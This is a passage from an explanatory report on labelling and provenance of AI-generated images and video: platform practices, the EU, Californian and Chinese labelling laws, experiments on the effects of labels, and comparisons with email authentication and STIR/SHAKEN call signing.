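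YouTube sensibly lets creators remove a label that came from its internal detection system, but not one based on a more reliable signal.

Platforms do gain something from labelling. Users say they want all AI material labelled, labels help people recognise it, and a platform that knows what is synthetic can show less of it to people who dislike it. But some studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite found that labels made people more inclined to believe misleading AI posts that had none, so if platforms label only a third of deepfakes, the other two-thirds may become more convincing.

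Meta's interests are particularly mixed because it promotes AI video as well as labelling it. In September 2025 it launched Vibes, a feed made up entirely of AI clips (PYMNTS's *Social Media Overhaul Platforms to Separate AI Content*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued that platforms should concentrate on "fingerprinting real media" rather than labelling AI content (quoted in *Dream machine*, 2026). Kodera describes the same shift among broadcasters, from exposing fakes to signing genuine footage. The argument has some merit, since deceivers have every reason to remove an AI label, whereas a signature is something honest photographers want to keep. But so few genuine pictures are signed that a missing signature is almost no evidence of a fake.

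Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator in 2025 that disclosure was "not the highest priority for platforms". Brendan Quinn of IPTC said that platforms had the talent to adopt C2PA tomorrow and lacked only the will.

### What the laws require

Three jurisdictions have gone furthest in replacing voluntary promises with duties. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

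| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | AI services and platforms | Mark AI content, check uploads and label them | September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI | Put machine-readable marks on all output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users who make deepfakes | Disclose visibly that AI made them | 2 August 2026 |
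| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers with at least a million users | Mark output and offer a public detector | 2 August 2026 |
| California's 2025 amendment | Large online platforms | Show provenance data and don't knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
| California's 2025 amendment | Camera and phone makers | Offer provenance data on new devices | 1 January 2028 |

California's law was due to take effect in January 2026, but a 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026 to match the EU's. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set that date for everyone, but under an amendment in force since late July 2026, AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

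Article 50 leaves a large gap on social media. It requires companies that make generators to mark the output, and professionals who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but it does not cover people who post for purely personal reasons or require platforms to label anything.

An older EU law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. The Act lists prominent labels on deceptive generated media as one way to do this, but doesn't require them. Official guidance from 2024 also recommends that labels stay attached when people reshare a post, but the download tests show that this mostly doesn't happen. Outsiders can't easily track what platforms do, because the public database where platforms report their moderation decisions has no category for labels.

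A voluntary code of practice fills in some details of Article 50. By August 2026, 82 organisations had signed the section under which AI providers agree to build a detector, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. OpenAI helped write the code and publicly backed it. The code also includes standard EU icons for AI content, which platforms could use instead of their assorted labels.

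China's rules apply directly to platforms as well as AI services. An AI service must add both a visible label and hidden metadata. A platform must check uploads for that metadata and label them according to the strength of the evidence. The label has one wording if the metadata confirm that AI made the item, a weaker one if only the user says so, and a third if the platform merely suspects it. Chinese platforms have not been audited the way Western ones have, so it's hard to say how well this works.

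California's amendment is the first of these Western laws to require platforms to show provenance data, not just add it. To comply, platforms will have to preserve C2PA data when users upload files, at least where technically feasible. India, South Korea and Vietnam have also passed or prepared labelling rules.

### Early signs of compliance

California's requirement that companies offer a public detector started poorly. In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS looked at thirteen companies with enough traffic to fall under the law, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

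Some companies have since acted. OpenAI said it extended its marks to text to comply with the AI Act, a clear case of a law changing behaviour. Google opened its detector two months after the California duty began, though it had been testing the site since 2025 and already offered checks in Gemini. C2PA announced that TikTok joined its steering committee on 28 July, five days before the two laws took effect, though the timing could be a coincidence.

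The laws explain less of the improvement in platforms' labelling. Instagram and TikTok did better in September than in March, although neither the EU nor California yet required them to label anything. Generators may have marked their output more consistently as August approached, which would give platforms more marks to read. YouTube's label rate rose sharply for videos uploaded from July 2026 onwards, soon after it introduced its own detection system in May.

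The platform duty begins in January, which allows a cleaner test. Researchers could upload the same 17 files from California shortly before and after it takes effect, then download them and check whether the credentials are still there. An increase in surviving credentials over those few weeks would be hard to attribute to anything but the law.

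## Do the lessons from email carry over to AI provenance?

People who promote provenance often cite email as the precedent. Petronella Tech, a security company, wrote that proving where creative work came from is becoming "as fundamental as SPF/DKIM is to email integrity". The two systems have many parts in common.

| Email | Closest part of provenance |
|---|---|
| DKIM signature | Signed metadata, such as Content Credentials |
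| Sender reputation | Lists of trusted signers |
| Bayesian filter | Classifier |
| Mailing list that edits messages | Platform that recompresses uploads |
| DMARC | Nothing yet |
| Google and Yahoo's 2024 rules for bulk senders | California's rules for platforms, from January 2027 |

A DKIM signature and a signed manifest use the same mathematics, but their signers vouch for different things. A bank that signs an email notice is responsible for its contents. The company that signs a picture is often the maker of the camera or image generator, such as Nikon or OpenAI, and it can vouch for how the file was made but not for a caption that someone else adds.

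A list of trusted signers is a weak substitute for sender reputation. It shows whose certificates a checker should accept, but not how often a signer's past files misled people. Even if someone kept such a record, a camera maker's score would average over all its customers, just as Gmail's reputation averages over everyone with a Gmail account.

AI-image classifiers lack the reliable user corrections that made Bayesian spam filters work. Most people know at a glance whether they wanted an email, but they can't reliably tell whether a picture is AI-made. For *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed one group of people social media posts in which every AI image was labeled. Afterwards, 67.3% of them said they had noticed unlabeled AI images. A "report AI" button would therefore collect many wrong reports. Platforms can train classifiers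 on watermarked pictures instead, but then the classifiers learn least about generators that add no watermark.

Platforms that recompress uploads damage credentials much as mailing lists damage DKIM signatures, but platforms can repair the damage more easily. Bob's provider sees a message only after the list has edited it, so it has to trust the list's account of the original. A platform receives the original file, so it can check the credential itself before compressing the picture. ARC's weakness was that receivers had never heard of many small lists. This matters less for pictures, because people see a large share of them on a few platforms.

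### What would play the part of DMARC?

DMARC tied the verified domain to the address the reader sees, and it would be hard to do the same for pictures. Suppose a broadcaster signs all its video, and a fraudster posts an AI clip with the broadcaster's logo in the corner. As a counterpart to DMARC's "reject" policy, the broadcaster could state in a public record that it signs everything, so that platforms can distrust unsigned clips presented as its own. A mail server can apply such a policy because the From address is text that it can compare with the verified domain. To tell from the logo that a clip is presented as the broadcaster's, a platform would need image-recognition software, which makes mistakes. The platform could easily require a signature on clips from the broadcaster's own account, but that would only stop someone who had hijacked the account.

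Platforms could still show viewers the name of a verified signer. Email has a version of this called BIMI, in which a domain owner publishes a logo for mail programs to display. *The Honor System Is Ending*, an essay comparing systems of signed trust, describes BIMI as the layer that made email authentication visible.

The essay also says the defining property of all such systems is that "Nobody is told when any of it breaks." This is a fair description of Content Credentials, though not of DMARC, which sends reports to domain owners. A news agency has to upload and download test files to find out whether its photographs lose their credentials on a platform. Kodera advises broadcasters to measure how many credentials survive their own production systems and to require C2PA support when they buy equipment. Platforms could also send signers daily counts of files that arrived with intact or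 broken credentials. But they couldn't count the files that had lost their credentials completely, because nothing in such a file identifies the signer unless it also has a watermark. DMARC reports include unsigned email because it still has a From address.

DMARC's gradual policy would be easier to copy. A platform could first record credentials without acting on them, then display them, and only later count a missing signature against an account whose owner had promised to sign everything.

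Large platforms could demand credentials from advertisers, much as Google and Yahoo demanded authentication from bulk senders in 2024. But so far most of the pressure has come from governments, and some of it is on the platforms themselves.

### Would anyone start, and would platforms follow?

A newspaper that signs its photographs today probably gains little from its readers. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Some of the photographs had a credit, and some of the AI images a label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little. But many people thought the real photograph was synthetic, and believing an image was AI-made cut demand by about 10 percentage points, even when the image was genuine. A signature that convinced readers would therefore be valuable, but the credits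 and labels did little to correct their mistakes.

Signing is more useful between organisations that deal with each other regularly. A broadcaster can check the signature on an agency's photograph even if nobody else signs anything, much as Yahoo could check PayPal's mail in 2007. A guide from IPTC (2026) answers questions from broadcasters, publishers and news agencies about cost, security and privacy. PayPal's private arrangement eventually became DMARC, so signing seems most likely to spread through similar arrangements.

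Platforms have weaker incentives to identify AI content than mailbox providers had to stop spam. Providers paid to handle spam, and their customers hated it. Platforms can earn money from AI content that holds people's attention, and some of them also offer tools for making it.

Labels may reduce engagement less than platforms fear, though. Some research has linked AI labels to lower engagement, but *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites one experiment in which labels didn't significantly change reported engagement and another in which plain AI labels had little effect on people's intentions to engage. Labels warning that a post could mislead were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. These experiments relied on what people said they would do, and platforms have better data on actual behavior.

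### How labels affect unlabelled content

A spam filter can quietly lower a message's score, and a mistake usually affects one sender and one reader. An AI label, by contrast, is visible to everyone who sees the post, and many people take it as an accusation. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures. An article in Tech Policy Press linked Meta's labels to C2PA signals and argued that the amount of editing is a poor test, because changing one word in a politician's speech can mislead people. Gmail avoided this kind of dispute by counting as spam whatever its users reported, but there is no agreed definition of "AI-made".

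Labels also change what people believe about other posts. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU the same 24 posts and asked whether each claim was true. The posts paired real photographs or AI images with true or false claims, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, another saw labels on all the AI images, and a third saw wrong labelling on two of every six images.

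People judged a false claim with a labelled AI image correctly 84.9% of the time, compared with 82.1% when the image had no label. But the groups that saw labels believed fewer of the true claims with AI images and more of the false claims with real photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with the average on a standard measure, where 0 means guessing, falling from 0.47 to 0.41. For an unbiased judge, that is roughly a drop from 59% correct to 58%. The drop is tiny, but supporters of labels would have hoped for a rise. People relied on the labels even in the group where some were wrong. True stories with AI images were scarce, so the researchers had to write captions for that combination themselves, which is a weakness of the experiment.

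In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested partial labelling, which is closer to what platforms do. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI images, and asked whether the events had really happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random, and a control group saw none. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09, whether it read "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Ratings of images without labels rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

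On these numbers, labels would raise total belief in deepfakes only if platforms labelled fewer than about one in six. In the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues checked, platforms had labelled about a third. At that rate, for every labelled deepfake, belief in it falls by 0.09 and belief in two unlabelled ones rises by a total of 0.04, so labels still do more good than harm. The true threshold may be even lower, because belief rose by 0.024 for genuine photographs but by only a statistically uncertain 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. However, the estimate leaves out real photographs with false captions, which people in the larger experiment believed more often when labels were present.

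Two more survey experiments, with 11,044 people in total, found similar side effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic, and that labels made people less willing to believe and share posts even when the claims were true.

Labels on text may have less effect of any kind. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some nothing about the author. Of those who were told who wrote it, 94.6% believed the label, but the labels did not significantly change how much the messages persuaded people.

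A platform could avoid most of these side effects by using marks the way mailbox providers use SPF, as one of many hidden signals in ranking and moderation. But viewers would then learn nothing about where a picture came from.

### Liars, old photographs and people at risk

SPF and DKIM didn't need spammers to cooperate, because honest senders wanted receivers to recognise them. Honest photographers want the same, but makers of deceptive AI content don't. The mock rejection form had a box for ideas that depend on such people cooperating: "Requires too much cooperation from spammers". The objection is weaker for marks that the AI company adds by default, since a deceiver has to remove them or find a model without them.

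An email has to pass through the recipient's mail server, which can refuse it. Pictures spread through feeds, private messages, television and screenshots, and nobody can check them all. Platforms also can't refuse unsigned pictures, because most genuine ones are unsigned.

Credentials will become common on photographs more slowly than signatures did on email. People rarely circulate an email for years after it is sent, so most mail in transit has a signature soon after most senders adopt DKIM. Photographs circulate for decades, and a genuine picture from 1994 will never have a credential from its camera. Its owner can sign it now, but the signature proves only that the owner had that file on the day of signing.

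Signing can also endanger people. A photographer at a banned protest, or a source who leaks a video, may not want the file to record when, where and with what device they made it. Email has a milder form of this problem, because anyone who obtains a leaked message and the right public key can use its DKIM signature to prove the message is genuine.

C2PA describes its system as opt-in and says it should meet privacy requirements and consider human rights. Making signatures optional protects people only while unsigned pictures are normal. If platforms or courts began to expect a signature, a witness in a dictatorship would have to choose between being identified and not being believed.

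Engineers can reduce the risk but not remove it. If thousands of cameras share a key, a signature doesn't reveal which camera took a picture, but one dishonest owner can discredit all of them. If each camera has its own key, the maker can revoke just that key, but anyone can see that two pictures came from the same device. Apple's Reference Image system hides the device from outsiders, but everyone has to trust Apple's servers.

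### Signed phone calls as a second test

Phone companies in the United States already use something close to DKIM because the law requires it. Robocallers, who make automated calls in bulk, often fake the number that appears on the recipient's phone, so phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to sign that number.

*Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, describes how call authentication works. The caller's phone company adds a signed token to the data that sets up the call. The token contains the caller's number, the company's name and a grade. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that they have the right to use the number, a B means it knows only the customer, and a C means it knows neither. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the result when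 deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam.

Congress called for STIR/SHAKEN in a 2019 law, and the FCC ordered phone companies to use it on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021, though smaller companies could get extensions. Five years later, in August 2026, 54.8% of the calls that TransNexus's customers received from other phone companies were signed. That was the highest share TransNexus, which sells STIR/SHAKEN software, had ever seen, according to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026).

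Many call signatures disappear in transit because older phone links drop them, much as social media platforms drop metadata. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) reports that in 2025, 85% of the traffic between the largest American carriers had signatures, but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones did. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), TransNexus wondered whether some signers were deliberately using old links to hide who had signed the calls. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) discusses fixing the loss by sending the signed token separately over the internet. This resembles the proposal to put a number in a picture's watermark so that a checker can look up a lost manifest.

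Robocalls didn't fall when the requirement took effect. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports a record 5.5 billion in October 2022, and adds that many robocalls now had signatures that made them look more legitimate. The best long series is in *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (2024), by Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves. Between April 2019 and May 2024, they received about ten million calls on phone numbers that existed only to attract unwanted ones. They estimated that robocalls had declined by 25% to 50% over the long term, but could not attribute this to any single cause. The share of unwanted calls with a signature rose from about 60% in November 2021 to about 80% in May 2024. About half of the calls in 2024 had an A.

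Robocallers had done what spammers did with SPF, but an A attestation still has some value. In TransNexus's figures for August 2026, 3.2% of all calls were robocalls, compared with 1.6% of calls with an A and 7.8% of calls with a C. Calls with an A were therefore about half as likely to be robocalls as calls overall, a reduction similar to the one Gmail got from verifying a sender's domain in 2006.

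The grades also depend on companies judging their own customers. The ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. STI-GA (2026), the body that sets the rules on who may sign, described one review that identified only 52 companies for possible removal and led to the removal of only a few. C2PA will also have to decide whether to remove any signer on its list that turns out to be careless.

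Enforcement against particular phone companies worked better, though slowly and on a small scale. Prasad and colleagues found that about 99% of the robocall campaigns named in one set of Federal Trade Commission actions stopped. Those campaigns accounted for only 5.5% of the robocalls in the study, and the investigations came an average of 387 days after the first recorded call. Signatures can speed up investigations by helping trace calls to their source.

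Whether STIR/SHAKEN counts as a success depends on the measure. In its first report to Congress, the FCC found it effective at authenticating calls when companies applied it correctly, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2023), a law firm's newsletter. By 2025 the FCC was asking whether to judge the system by its effect on robocalls instead (Mintz, 2025). Its 2026 proposal would set stricter conditions for an A and end some exemptions. A separate proposal would require phone companies to send the caller's verified identity to the recipient's phone when they show an A, which is close to what DMARC did for the From address.

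People in the industry disagree about the lesson. Seth Walton of TNS, which publishes the robocall report, credited signing and newer networks with putting the largest carriers in a strong position against robocalls. Eric Priezkalns, in Commsrisk's *Academics Find Reduction in US Robocalls but Spammers Have Adapted to STIR/SHAKEN*, thought the money would be better spent on large banks of bait numbers run by phone companies. Many robocalls ask the victim to call a number back, so companies could collect those numbers and block calls to them. Cutting off payments to spammers relied on the same reasoning. For a fraudulent AI video, the equivalent would be to go after the bank account or website it sends people to.

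### Which objections have come up before?

Critics of Content Credentials point out that platforms strip them, that a valid one doesn't make a picture honest, and that few pictures have one. People similarly objected that forwarding broke SPF, that spammers published SPF records too, and that at first few messages came from domains with one. They were right, but SPF spread anyway, because a pass was useful and receivers could treat a failure as "unknown". The objections to Content Credentials are good reasons not to treat a credential as proof, but weak reasons to expect that nobody will use credentials. The history of phone calls also shows that a verified name is of little use until someone keeps a record of what has been signed under it, and nobody yet does this for pictures.

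Other objections resemble the ones that proved right about proof-of-work, which would have burdened honest heavy senders more than spammers with hijacked PCs. People who want to deceive can avoid AI marks by using an unmarked model, while photographers who retouch a real picture with an AI tool have their pictures labelled. A rule that treated unsigned pictures as suspect would be worse, because it would penalise people who share old photographs, use cheap phones or have good reasons to hide their identity, just as compulsory proof-of-work puzzles would have shut out mailing lists.

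Proof-of-work also depended on receivers refusing unstamped mail. Provenance doesn't have that problem as long as platforms act only on the marks they find. A watermark in a fake picture of a flood is useful even if most other fakes have none.
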